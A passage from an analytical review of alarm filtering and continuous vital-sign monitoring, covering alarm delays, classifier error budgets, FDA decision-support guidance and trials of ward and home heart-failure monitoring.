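| Low systolic blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heart rate | 40 to 35 beats a minute | 8% | 55% | 97% |

The delay helped much more with heart rate alarms than with blood pressure alarms, probably because a cuff takes single measurements, so a wrong reading isn't replaced by a correct one ten seconds later. A hospital that applied the same delay to every alarm would therefore see little benefit for some of them.

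These reductions are upper bounds. The unit's data did not show which readings would have kept falling past the new limit, so some of the alarms counted as removed would have sounded later. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes Philips equipment with a more flexible delay, which depends on how far and for how long a reading is past its limit.

Longer alarm delays can reduce the number of early warnings. The Amsterdam monitor waited for seven abnormal measurements in a row, or 14 minutes, before sounding an alarm. When van Rossum and colleagues extended this to 24 minutes, alarms fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.25 per patient per day, but the rule gave early warning of 6 complications instead of 7. A difference of one complication is too small to show how many warnings a longer delay would lose, but it is in the expected direction.

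### Rules that combine severity with duration

The Copenhagen rules shorten the delay before an alert as the reading gets worse, rather than using a fixed delay. A heart rate of 111 must last an hour before the software sends an alert, and one above 130 must last half an hour. A systolic blood pressure below 90 must last 30 minutes, but a single measurement below 70 triggers an alert.

The oxygen rule has four levels, from 92% for an hour to 80% for one minute. Suppose a patient's saturation falls to 91% at 2:00 a.m., drops to 87% at 2:40 and recovers to 94% at 2:52. It stays at or below 92% for only 52 minutes, so the one-hour level never triggers an alert. But by 2:50 it has been at or below 88% for ten minutes, so the software sends one alert. A system that alerted immediately at 92% and repeated the alert every ten minutes would have sent about six. If the patient had recovered at 2:49,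 the Copenhagen rules would not have sent an alert.

If the software keeps only the highest saturation value in each five-minute window before applying the rules, it may remove a three-minute fall to 78%. The fall would then not trigger the one-minute rule at the strictest level.

With both steps in place, the median fell to 5 alerts per patient per day, 93% below the unfiltered median, but a quarter of patients still had 13 or more a day. Sigvardt and colleagues put the overall reduction at 84% (95% confidence interval 81% to 87%), which is probably the better guide to workload because staff have to answer every patient's alerts.

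For oxygen at least, the severity and duration rules worked as their designers intended, since most of the alerts they removed were for mild readings. After artefact removal, alerts at the 92% level averaged 19 per patient per day, and the rules cut this to 1. Alerts at the 80% level averaged 1.8 both before and after applying the rules.

Sigvardt and colleagues say that their study cannot show whether filtering preserves signs of deterioration. Fourteen patients had a serious adverse event within 30 days, but only the three mentioned earlier had one during monitoring or in the following day. Filtering cut their alerts in the 24 hours before the event from 17, 22 and 34 to 0, 3 and 8. It is alarming that one of the three had no alerts left, but the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 1% to 91%.

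The filter hid alerts that might have mattered, but the unfiltered counts gave little warning either. All three patients had fewer than 36 alerts a day, while three-quarters of patients had more. Monitoring could end before the event, so some of the 24 hours may have had no data. Even so, a nurse who ranked patients by raw alert count would have put these three near the bottom.

A second Copenhagen study shows why duration may be a weak sign of complications. Guldager, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Vital signs during complication-free recovery after major surgery*, measured each patient's longest spell of abnormal readings over up to three days. For saturation below 88%, the median was 9 minutes in both the 277 patients without complications and the 323 with them. A ten-minute rule would have sent an alert for nearly half of the patients who recovered normally. For saturation below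 92%, the median was longer in patients without complications (58 minutes) than in those with them (40 minutes).

The comparison probably understates how useful duration is. The researchers counted any complication in the first 30 days, including those that arose after monitoring or were unrelated to breathing, and they stopped using a patient's data once staff confirmed the complication. They also wrote, misleadingly, that an alert for 45 minutes below 88% would go off for half of the patients without complications. In their results, three-quarters of those patients had no spell longer than 31 minutes, so the true share must be under a quarter.

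Alerts for fast heart rates have the opposite problem. Only 5% of patients without complications had a heart rate above 130 for more than 20 minutes, so a rule that sends an alert only after half an hour would rarely send one for these patients. But Guldager and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 7% of patients with serious adverse events had a spell that long, so the rule would rarely send an alert for them either.

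### Limits fitted to the patient

A resting heart rate of 50 may be normal for one patient and a warning sign in another. Van Rossum and colleagues tried to allow for this by using each patient's first 24 hours of readings to set personal limits, so that later readings in the highest or lowest 1% of that range could trigger an alarm. They also tested lower limits at night, when heart and breathing rates fall, and alarms based on a trend over four hours:

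| Alarm rule | Alarms per patient per day | Complications with early warning | Alarms judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49 | 7 of 18 | 59% |
| Longer delay | 0.25 | 6 of 18 | 50% |
| Lower limits at night | 0.45 | 7 of 18 | 55% |
| Personal limits | 1.81 | 10 of 18 | 83% |
| Four-hour trend | 3.47 | 9 of 18 | 94% |

Personal limits gave more early warnings but nearly quadrupled the number of alarms. This is partly because about 2% of a patient's readings will fall outside the limits even when nothing is wrong, if the readings vary as they did on the first day. The first day after surgery may also be a poor baseline, since the patient could be in pain or already developing a complication.

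In this study, lower night-time limits removed a few alarms without losing any early warnings, but they applied equally to every patient. The results do not show the same benefit for personal limits, although Sigvardt and colleagues cite the study as evidence that patient-specific baselines can reduce false alerts while maintaining sensitivity.

Combining higher upper limits after surgery, higher limits during the day and the longer delay gave the best result, with early warning of 11 complications and 0.59 alarms per patient per day. This is odd because all three changes make it harder to set off an alarm, and each reduced both alarms and early warnings when used alone. A stricter limit can split one long episode into several shorter ones, each with its own alarm, but van Rossum and colleagues do not show that this explains the result. They also chose each rule's settings by trying three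 options on the same 39 patients, so the figures are likely better than they would be on new patients.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to separate true alarms from false ones using examples that experts have labelled. Many researchers work on alarms for ventricular tachycardia, the fast heart rhythm that produced so many false alarms in San Francisco. Their main public test is VTaC, a collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three American hospitals. Of these alarms, 71% are false.

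Accuracy on a benchmark can hide dangerous mistakes. *SigmaMedStat* (Ramachandran, 2026) describes a classifier trained on 498 recordings from an older collection that covers several heart rhythms. The classifier splits the last minute before each alarm into six parts, because a real change in rhythm tends to develop gradually, while an artefact often appears suddenly. Given one genuine and one false alarm, it ranked the genuine one higher about 82% of the time. At its default cut-off, it rejected 288 of 340 false alarms but also 65 of 158 genuine ones.

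A lower cut-off would save some of those 65 but also mean more false alarms. It might not save enough, because the classifier was more than 80% confident in 85 of its 117 errors of both kinds. Ramachandran concludes that the classifier is not ready to work on its own.

VTaC researchers use a score that penalises missed emergencies:

A filter's score is (true alarms kept + false alarms silenced) ÷ (true alarms kept + false alarms silenced + false alarms kept + 5 × true alarms silenced).

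Silencing a genuine alarm therefore counts five times as much as letting a false one through. Ramachandran's classifier, which silenced 41% of genuine alarms, would still score about 50 out of 100 on this formula, while a monitor that silenced nothing would score 32. A high score alone doesn't prove that a filter is safe, so readers also need to know how many genuine alarms it silenced.

### An error budget for silenced alarms

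In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) set a limit on harmful mistakes before choosing how many alarms to silence. Their classifier uses heart and pulse traces to estimate the probability that a ventricular tachycardia alarm is real. The software keeps the alarm if the probability is high, silences it if the probability is low, and otherwise defers it for human review.

The error budget is the largest acceptable share of genuine alarms among those silenced. Syed and Yasaei want to be 95% confident that the true share is within the budget, so a low error rate in their sample is not enough. Suppose the budget is 5% and a cut-off silences 40 alarms, all of them false. If the true error rate were 5%, this would still happen about 13% of the time. It takes 59 silenced alarms without a mistake to reach 95% confidence.

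Trying many cut-offs raises the number of alarms that each must silence without a mistake, because one of them may look safe by luck. Syed and Yasaei considered 59 cut-offs for the probability and, after correcting for multiple attempts, found that a cut-off needs at least 138 silenced alarms without a mistake. They also tried combining each cut-off with 15 levels of a score for signal reliability. This produced 885 candidates and raised the minimum to 191, but the reliability score did not improve the results.

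The benchmark's standard test set has 137 genuine and 345 false alarms. Over three training runs, the simpler version suppressed an average of 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones (2, 3 and 1 genuine alarms in the respective runs). Its benchmark score was 83, which Syed and Yasaei describe as level with the best published system.

Those runs used the same calibration data to choose a cut-off and to certify it, which is valid with the correction. Syed and Yasaei also tried a stricter check, in which they chose the cut-off on one part of the data and tested it on another. Many runs then failed to certify a 5% budget:

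| Data and candidate cut-offs | Runs certified | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard split, 59 or 885 candidates | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Repeated splits of the full collection, 885 candidates | 1 of 15 | 14 |
| Repeated splits, 59 candidates | 6 of 15 | 9 |
| Repeated splits, number of candidates chosen from the data | 8 of 15 | 7 |

A run fails when the data could not rule out that the filter silenced too many genuine alarms, so the software suppresses nothing. Splitting the calibration data leaves fewer alarms for each step. Syed and Yasaei estimate that 885 candidates would need about 4,000 labelled alarms for every run to pass, but only 1,555 were available. The last row is somewhat optimistic because they devised that method after seeing the 885 candidates do badly.

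The budget limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, but a clinician would probably want to know what share of genuine alarms the filter silences. With 885 candidates and a 5% budget, the filter silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms (2.4%) across the repeated splits. With a 10% budget, it silenced 690 (16%), which was within the budget because it also silenced more than 9,000 false alarms. A 10% error budget therefore does not guarantee that the filter keeps at least 90% of genuine alarms, though a hospital could easily assume that it does.

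The budget also holds only on average. About 6% of the alarms had no usable pulse signal, which helps show whether the heart is pumping abnormally. Of the 213 suppressed alarms in this group, 16 (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 2.9% when all signals were present. A hospital could choose not to suppress alarms without a pulse signal, which would add few false alarms because so few alarms lack one.

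The guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, but the benchmark averages two alarms per recording. The benchmark also excludes alarms that the experts could not confidently label, which are probably among the hardest to classify. Deferral would also be awkward at the bedside, because a possible ventricular tachycardia can't wait for later review. A deferred alarm would probably have to sound, so staff would get less relief than they might expect from deferral.

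### Filters that use context

Some alerts can be interpreted only with information that isn't in the signal. An oxygen saturation of 87% may be usual for someone with chronic obstructive lung disease but would worry a clinician in most other patients. The Copenhagen rules used the same oxygen thresholds for everyone, although about half of the patients had this disease.

*Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) presents a filter for home monitoring that accounts for such differences. It combines sensor readings with the patient's records and reported activity, and labels each piece of information with its source. Six software components, which they call agents, then look for particular explanations, such as a displaced probe, exercise or a lung condition. If the agents disagree, another component decides whether to suppress the alert or pass it to staff. Misro and colleagues say the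 agents follow fixed rules, but they also mention prompts and model settings, so it is unclear whether the system uses a language model.

The filter suppressed 82 of 98 simulated false alerts. It suppressed every alert for which only one of the five agents had a clear explanation, but only 21 of the 30 in which it had to settle a conflict. It also failed on all three cases in which a probe problem coincided with a medical condition. This is a serious weakness for home monitoring, because a patient with lung disease can also have a loose sensor.

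The test included no genuine emergencies. A filter that suppressed every alert would have scored 98 out of 98, so the result can't show whether this one is safe. The team also built the test cases from the same categories of false alert that the agents look for, which makes the cases easier than real data. Syed and Yasaei's study has stronger evidence because it used real alarms and counted the genuine ones its filter lost. Context may still help, particularly for patients whose normal readings look abnormal, but Misro and colleagues have not yet tested it on such patients.

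### A noise filter at the bedside

Oh and colleagues tested their noise filter in an intensive care unit at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea. In the first trial, they connected 17 patients for three days to both a Korean monitor, the M50, and an established Philips monitor. They then improved the M50's noise filter and repeated the trial with 11 new patients. A heart rhythm specialist compared each alarm with the trace.

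| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| M50: share of alarms that were false | 71.75% | 27.61% |
| Philips monitor: share of alarms that were false | 29.54% | 15.54% |
| M50: false alarms caused by noise | 105 | 13 |
| Philips monitor: false alarms caused by noise | 14 | 11 |

The Philips monitor's false alarm rate also fell by almost half, although the team had changed only the M50, so some of the improvement probably came from differences between the patients. Noise-related false alarms are better evidence that the new filter worked, because they fell sharply on the M50 and hardly changed on the Philips monitor. Even after the update, the M50 had a higher false alarm rate than the Philips monitor.

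Nurses' NASA-TLX workload scores for the M50 fell from 38.32 in the first trial to 17.67 in the second. Oh and colleagues credit the filter, but this is unconvincing because the two monitors' scores did not differ significantly in either trial, even though the M50 had by far the higher false alarm rate in the first. If false alarms had caused most of the workload, nurses should have rated the M50 as more demanding in that trial. The trials also involved different nurses, 29 in the first and 13 in the second, and the second group may have had easier shifts or patients who needed less care.

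The specialist reviewed only alarms that sounded, so the study could not detect arrhythmias that the filter hid. The M50 could hide them because it stops analysing the heart rhythm while it detects noise. It displays a "noise signal" message, so staff know that something needs attention, which they would not know if it silently discarded the reading. But if a patient's heart rhythm became dangerous while he was moving, the nurse would see a message about signal quality instead of an alarm. Researchers could find out how often that happens by recording the unfiltered trace and having the specialist review it too.

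### Who answers for a silenced alarm

If a filter silences a genuine alarm, nurses can't respond to it, so the obvious people to question are those who designed the filter, connected it to the monitors or chose its settings.

IEC 60601-1-8, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the international standard for medical alarms. The current version (IEC, 2020) sets safety and performance requirements for alarm systems, including priorities based on urgency, consistent signals and consistent markings for the state of the controls. A 2020 amendment added definitions of alarm fatigue, nuisance alarms and "distributed" alarm systems, in which several connected devices handle an alarm. IEC also defined the integrator's role in such systems. These terms help a hospital and its suppliers describe who does what, but the standard covers how equipment handles alarms, and complying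 with it does not settle who is legally liable for a patient's injury.

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from being classed as a medical device, but only if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one criterion rules out software intended to analyse a medical image or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. The law firm's article covers guidance that the FDA revised on 6 January 2026.

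According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not form a "pattern" by themselves under the revision, while continuous or streaming measurements come from a signal acquisition system. Software that checks the blood pressure a nurse enters every six hours might therefore meet this criterion. The Copenhagen rules, the Yongin noise filter and Syed and Yasaei's classifier all process continuous signals, so they would probably count as devices if a company sold them in the United States for clinical use.

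The exemption also requires that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and someone responding to an urgent alert, such as one for a possible cardiac arrest, has little time to do so. National Law Review reports that the revised guidance considers both how urgent a decision is and how much of it the software automates, so urgent software remains more likely to count as a device. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the January revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

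The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, replaced the version dated 6 January. Its recommendations are not legally binding, although the law they interpret is. If a filter is a device, its manufacturer is responsible to the FDA for its safety and performance. The hospital remains responsible for how it uses the filter, especially if it loosens the limits or sends alerts to a phone that nobody is carrying.

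More changes may follow. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI, a step that could affect future filters built on language models. In October, the agency included AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

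## Trials of continuous monitoring on wards and at home

Replaying old recordings can show how many alarms a filter would have sent, but an alarm helps a patient only if somebody responds to it. Several hospitals have tested this in trials that fitted all patients with the same sensors but hid the readings and alerts from staff for some of them, so the two groups differed mainly in what staff could see.

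### An alert budget in Cleveland

In the COSMOS pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, researchers first decided that nurses should get about three alerts per patient per day, then chose limits to match. They recorded oxygen saturation, heart rate and breathing rate in 100 patients after major surgery, without showing staff the readings. They used 6,082 hours of this data to model how many alerts different limits and delays would produce, and chose settings that gave 2.3 per patient per day.

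In *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, Syan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) list the alert limits they took from the pilot for their trial. An alert is triggered if oxygen saturation stays below 85% for 90 seconds or falls below 80% at all, if the heart rate is below 45 or above 130 for 30 seconds, or if breathing is very slow, very fast or absent. A patient could spend a whole night at 86% saturation without triggering an alert, but would have triggered one after ten minutes under the Copenhagen home-monitoring rules.

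The researchers then randomised 150 new patients. According to the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Continuous Versus Intermittent Postoperative Monitoring on Surgical Ward Oxygen Interventions*, the team reviewed one group's readings around the clock and told nurses about alerts. Nurses judged 82% of the alerts useful and intervened about 60% more often in this group than in the other, mostly by giving more oxygen. Abnormal readings lasted 25% less time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 49% less to 10% more.

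A second version of the trial's abstract, dated January 2026, gives different numbers for the same patients. The chosen settings now produce 1.0 alert per patient per day in the model instead of 2.3, and the reduction in abnormal readings is 28% instead of 25%, still not statistically significant. The second version also reports 0.45 alerts per patient per day in the randomised phase, or 73 in total. It is probably a corrected republication, although it has its own identifier and is not labelled a correction. The total of 73 also fits the new figures better, because about 75 patients each generating 2.3 alerts a day for two days would have produced about 345.

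Nurses therefore received far fewer alerts than the original budget allowed, probably in part because they could change a patient's limits. At 0.45 alerts per patient per day, a 25-bed ward would have about 11 alerts a day, which would take nurses about 23 minutes at two minutes each. This excludes the work of watching the readings and calling the nurses, which a hospital would have to pay someone to do or automate with software.

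The 82% is also hard to interpret because nurses could class an alert as informative, important, critical or "false/distractive", and three of those four options were favourable. If "useful" covers all three, it includes alerts that informed a nurse but did not change care. Nurses also couldn't rate alerts that were never sent because the limits were strict. Aagaard, Olsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds* that the pilot did not assess how well its limits detected serious adverse events.

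### Two wards in North Carolina

*Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial on two surgical wards in Winston-Salem, each with about 25 beds. All the patients wore a wrist monitor. Staff could see the readings on one ward but not on the other, and the wards swapped roughly every four weeks for a year. Nurses in both groups still measured vital signs by hand every four hours. The researchers enrolled 3,791 patients but planned to analyse only those at higher risk, who were at least 65, or at least 45 with a cardiovascular risk factor such as diabetes. After other exclusions, 798 patients remained.

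When the readings were visible, the system sent an alert if a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%, heart rate rose above 110 beats per minute or mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) fell below 65 mmHg. Alerts went to a central screen and to the nurse's phone. If that nurse did not respond, the alerts went to other nurses on the ward and then to the unit manager.

In the comparison group, the researchers covered the wrist monitors and switched off the ordinary alarms, but kept fail-safe alerts for an oxygen saturation below 80%, a heart rate above 150 or a systolic pressure below 70. These alerts could have made the comparison group safer than patients in ordinary care and so hidden some of the benefit of monitoring. The effect was probably small, because patients in both groups spent less than 0.05 minutes beyond the fail-safe limits.

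| | Readings visible (404 patients) | Readings hidden (394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation below 90%, median minutes per 48 hours | 70.8 | 103.5 |
| Heart rate above 110, median minutes per 48 hours | 66.0 | 72.6 |
| Mean arterial pressure below 65, median minutes per 48 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Patients given new oxygen therapy | 224 | 214 |
| Patients given naloxone, which reverses opioids | 37 | 55 |
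| Patients with a rapid response call | 33 | 44 |
| Patients transferred to intensive care | 21 | 31 |
| Deaths in hospital | 4 | 7 |

Only the difference in oxygen saturation was statistically significant. Going by the medians, time below 90% fell by about a third, but the researchers' adjusted estimate is a 14% reduction (95% confidence interval 5% to 22%). That estimate compares geometric means, which limit the influence of a few patients with very long spells. It also adjusts for transfer to intensive care and death in hospital, which is an odd choice because monitoring might affect both, and adjusting for them could distort its estimated effect.

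The median share of the two days that patients spent below 90% fell from 3.6% to 2.5%. Khanna and colleagues say it is unclear whether that matters clinically. Monitoring had little chance to improve blood pressure, since more than half of the patients in each group had blood pressure that never fell below the limit.

The differences in transfers, rapid response calls and deaths all favour monitoring, but chance could easily explain them. If the true rates of transfer to intensive care were 8% and 5%, a trial would need roughly 1,050 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

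The researchers suggest that alarm fatigue may explain why staff did not give more treatment when they could see the readings. They could not check this. They had planned to grade nurses' responses, from doing nothing to calling the emergency team, but nurses had not documented what they did well enough.

Khanna and colleagues offer another explanation. A nurse who sees a low oxygen reading might wake the patient, reposition them to open the airway or ask them to breathe deeply, and none of this would appear among the recorded treatments. The oxygen result suggests that nurses did act on at least some alerts in this way, because an ignored alert can't raise a patient's saturation. Nurses have fewer quick remedies for a fast heart rate, which may come from pain, fever or blood loss, so alerts might reduce it less even if nurses responded to every one.

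The trial did not report how many alerts nurses received, but its results allow a rough estimate. With the readings visible, the typical patient spent 232 minutes per 48 hours, or nearly two hours a day, beyond at least one of the three limits. On a ward of 25 such patients, about two would be past a limit at any moment. The true figure could be lower, because the analysis covered only higher-risk patients, but this is a much heavier load than in Cleveland. If alarm fatigue did reduce the response, these limits would be a likely cause.

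### Disability after surgery

How well patients recover matters more to them than how long their readings are abnormal, and the Dutch SHEPHERD trial measured recovery directly. In *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* (2024), Posthuma, Breteler and colleagues asked patients about everyday difficulties before surgery and three months afterwards, and scored the answers. They counted a patient as newly disabled if the score had worsened by at least five points or the patient had died.

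The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all wards start with usual care and switch to the new treatment one after another. A chest patch measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes, but not oxygen saturation. If a reading stayed outside its limits for more than 14 minutes, an alarm sounded on the nurse's handset. The nurse then measured a full set of vital signs and calculated an early warning score, unless there was a harmless explanation, such as physiotherapy. The score adds up points for abnormal values.

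New disability occurred in 43.7% of patients with usual care and 39.1% of those with continuous monitoring. The trial stopped early because of the COVID-19 pandemic, with 747 of the planned 1,320 patients, so Posthuma and colleagues did not test the difference statistically. A rough calculation from the patients with complete answers, which does not account for differences between wards, gives a 95% confidence interval from 4 percentage points more new disability with monitoring to 13 points less.

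Only one ward had switched to monitoring before the trial ended, and all 230 monitored patients came from it, so that ward's staff or mix of patients could account for the result. Only 73.5% of monitored patients had a result for the main outcome, compared with 84.1% of the other patients, and those who didn't reply may have been recovering less well.

Staff recorded complications at least as often in monitored patients as in those receiving usual care, and 5.7% of monitored patients went from the ward to intensive care, compared with 4.3% with usual care. Posthuma and colleagues suggest that monitoring may have led nurses to notice more complications. This is possible, so the number of recorded complications is a poor measure of harm, because better monitoring could raise it even while patients did better. But the same numbers would also appear if monitoring had no benefit.

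Nurses in SHEPHERD probably received few alerts. In van Rossum's replay, a similar patch with the same 14-minute delay produced about one alarm per patient every two days and gave no early warning of most complications. SHEPHERD's alarm may therefore not have sounded for many of the patients it was meant to help.

### The Danish and London trials

The Danish WARD project randomised 400 patients after major surgery to continuous monitoring with real-time alerts or to the same monitoring with the readings hidden. Khanna and colleagues report that time below 88% saturation fell by an average of 47 minutes a day in the group with alerts. The North Carolina result comes to about 16 minutes a day. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the Danish system's use of AI and its display on mobile devices made the data easier to act on. The gap between the trials may be smaller than it looks, because the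 Danish figure is a difference in means, which a few patients with very low oxygen for many hours can change a lot, while the North Carolina figure is a difference in medians.

The Danish researchers ran a similar trial on medical wards, where patients have illnesses such as pneumonia. DecenTrialz's *Automated Alerts of Patient Deterioration vs. Routine Monitoring of High-risk Patients* lists a planned enrolment of 300 patients and an end date of December 2024. Aagaard and colleagues include data from this trial in their pooled analysis but do not report whether patients did better when their nurses received alerts.

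In London, Syan and colleagues finished recruiting 200 patients for the WARD-AMS trial by December 2025 and planned to submit the results by mid-2026. They are testing whether alerts shorten the time between a patient's first abnormal episode and a response from staff, and aim to cut it from 154 minutes to 60. Only about 15% of patients in an earlier pilot set off an alarm, so they expect the main comparison to depend on around 30 patients.

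The trial's definition of a response favours the alerts. In the alerting group, the trial can count a response as soon as a nurse logs that she has seen the alarm. Nurses in the other group never see an alarm, so the trial counts a response only when there is an emergency call, a transfer or an order for a major new treatment. The trial could therefore report a much faster response in the alerting group even if patients in both groups got treatment at the same time. The researchers also plan to measure the time to treatments such as antibiotics and oxygen, which will be more informative. Two of the researchers work for GE HealthCare, which makes the monitor.

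ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists two other, larger trials. *Postoperative Complications in Cancer Patients Monitored With Intelligent Continuous Monitoring* is a Danish follow-up with 504 participants, in which alerts go to nurses' smartphones. *Continuous Versus Intermittent Ward Monitoring* has an estimated 522 patients after major surgery. Both trials could detect a large effect on common complications but are too small to detect a plausible effect on deaths.

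Combining smaller trials has not settled the question either. Syan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which the odds of death were 5% lower with continuous monitoring and the odds of major complications 29% lower, but neither result was statistically significant. Non-randomised studies tend to have more favourable results. *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* (Rowland, Saha and colleagues, 2025), for example, matched monitored patients with similar unmonitored ones. Matching can't account for everything that influences who gets a monitor, so the randomised trials deserve more weight.

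### Whether fewer abnormal readings mean fewer complications

The trials in Cleveland and North Carolina and the Danish surgical trial all measured how long patients had abnormal readings. This duration would be a good substitute for measuring complications if patients whose readings were abnormal for longer were much more likely to have complications.

Aagaard and colleagues tested that link in data from six Danish studies, including both WARD trials. Of 1,077 patients with enough heart and breathing data, 326 had a serious adverse event within 30 days. The researchers added up how long each patient had spent beyond the usual limits during one day of monitoring. This total predicted events no better than chance. When a patient who later had an event was paired at random with one who did not, the patient with the event had spent longer beyond the limits in only about half of such pairs.

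An hour or more below 92% oxygen saturation during the day was a particularly poor warning sign. It occurred in 81% of the patients who had an event and 83% of those who did not. Alerts based on this threshold would notify nurses about most patients on a ward and tell them almost nothing about which ones were in danger.

The researchers then looked for better limits. The best they found for serious events of any kind were barely better than chance, but some limits did well for particular kinds of event. For example, a heart rate above 104 for at least 36 minutes ranked patients correctly 82% of the time for respiratory events during monitoring. However, only eight patients had such an event, and the researchers had tried 6,456 limits across the different kinds of event and groups of patients, so some would look good by luck.

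The link between abnormal readings and complications may be stronger than these results suggest, because only 43 of the 326 events happened while the patient was still wearing the sensors. A reading can't be expected to predict a wound infection three weeks later, and the results were somewhat better for events during monitoring. Poor prediction also doesn't prove that low oxygen is harmless. But a trial that reports half an hour less low oxygen has not shown that patients avoided complications. Guldager and colleagues found that patients without complications often had low readings too, and they warn that acting on every abnormal reading could lead to overtreatment.

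### Heart failure at home

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, and fluid can build up over days. A sudden gain in weight is often an early sign, so doctors hoped daily readings from home would let them adjust a patient's drugs before the patient needed hospital care.

The first large American trial found no benefit. Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues (2010), in *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*, randomised 1,653 people who had recently been in hospital. The monitoring group telephoned an automated system every day and entered their weight and symptoms on the keypad. Staff at their cardiology clinics reviewed the answers on weekdays. Within six months, 52.3% of the monitored patients had died or returned to hospital, compared with 51.5% of the control group.

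If a patient gained two kilograms on a Friday night, no one might have noticed until Monday. Many patients also sent little data, so slow review can't be the whole explanation. About one in seven never used the system, and by the last week only 55% were calling at least three times a week.

*Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients With Heart Failure* (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016) tested monitoring by a central team of nurses. The trial randomised 1,437 patients in California and offered about half of them regular telephone coaching and equipment that sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rate and symptoms to the nurses, who called when a value passed a limit. Within six months, 50.8% of this group and 49.2% of the patients with usual care were readmitted to hospital.

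A German trial, TIM-HF2, had a better result. Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure*, followed more than 1,500 patients for about a year. Monitored patients sent their weight, blood pressure, heart tracing, oxygen saturation and a rating of their own health every day. Doctors and nurses staffed a telemedical centre day and night, and software helped them prioritise high-risk patients. Monitored patients lost an average of 17.8 days a year to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays, compared with 24.2 days for the others. Their death rate was 30% lower (95% confidence interval 4% to 50%).

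Patients in TIM-HF2, the German trial, sent more types of data than those in the first American trial, so the volume of data alone can't explain why the American trial failed and TIM-HF2 succeeded. TIM-HF2 had a team dedicated to reading the data, doctors who could act on it at any hour, and software that put the most urgent patients first. In addition, 97% of its patients sent readings on at least 70% of days.

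The German researchers who ran TIM-HF2 had also made doctors available at all hours in an earlier home-monitoring trial of 710 patients, published in 2011, but the death rates in that trial's two groups were almost identical. For TIM-HF2, they chose patients who had been in hospital for heart failure within the past year and excluded those with major depression. A team that reads the data quickly may therefore help only patients who are likely to get worse and are able to take part.

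A newer approach relies on a single, more informative measurement. In the Dutch MONITOR-HF trial (2023), 348 patients received either usual care alone or usual care plus a small implanted sensor that measured pressure in the artery to the lungs. This pressure tends to rise before a patient gains weight or feels breathless. Patients with the sensor had 44% fewer hospital stays for heart failure than those without it. Patients and doctors knew who had a sensor, which may have influenced decisions about admission, but the result fits the idea that one informative measurement can be more useful than several weak ones.

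### Do these trials refute data overload?

A sceptic could argue that these trials are evidence against the claim that more data makes clinicians worse at their jobs. Hospitals gave nurses and doctors thousands of extra readings per patient, yet none of the trials clearly harmed patients, and a few helped them. If the extra data had made clinicians worse, some of the monitored patients should have done worse too.

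The argument would be stronger if staff had actually received all that data. In most of the trials, limits, delays or other people stood between the sensors and the clinician:

| Trial | Alert load | Who responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMOS pilot | 0.45 per patient per day | Ward nurses, after others reviewed the readings | Less time with abnormal readings, not significant |
| Khanna and colleagues | Not reported; typical patient past a limit for nearly two hours a day | Ward nurses, by phone | Less low oxygen; no significant change in recorded treatment |
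| Posthuma and colleagues | Not reported; probably about one per patient every two days | Ward nurses, by handset | Inconclusive |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Daily answers from patients | Clinic staff on weekdays | No benefit |
| Ong and colleagues | Daily readings, with calls when values passed a limit | Central team of nurses | No benefit |
| TIM-HF2 | Daily readings, prioritised by software | Dedicated doctors and nurses at all hours | Fewer days lost and fewer deaths |

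The COSMOS trial shows that nurses can manage a small number of selected alerts, about one per patient every two days, as most people would expect. The North Carolina trial is a better test of overload because its limits were looser. Its nurses kept up well enough to improve patients' oxygen, which suggests that a load of this size does not stop staff from responding altogether. But the researchers did not measure response times, errors, or whether other patients waited longer while nurses dealt with alerts.

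The unsuccessful trials are equally weak evidence that overload exists. Chaudhry's clinics may have had too much to read, but their patients also stopped calling. Monitoring was the main job of Ong's nurses, and they still made no difference. A trial can also fail because the readings don't predict what will happen to the patient, in which case reading them faster would not help. Aagaard's results suggest that many ward alerts have this problem.

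Comparing the trials can't separate these explanations, because the trials differed in patients, sensors and staff as well as in alerts. A hospital could do so by giving every patient the same monitor and randomly assigning wards to alert limits that trigger either few or many alerts. If nurses on the wards with more alerts answered true emergencies more slowly, or missed more of them, that would be direct evidence of overload.

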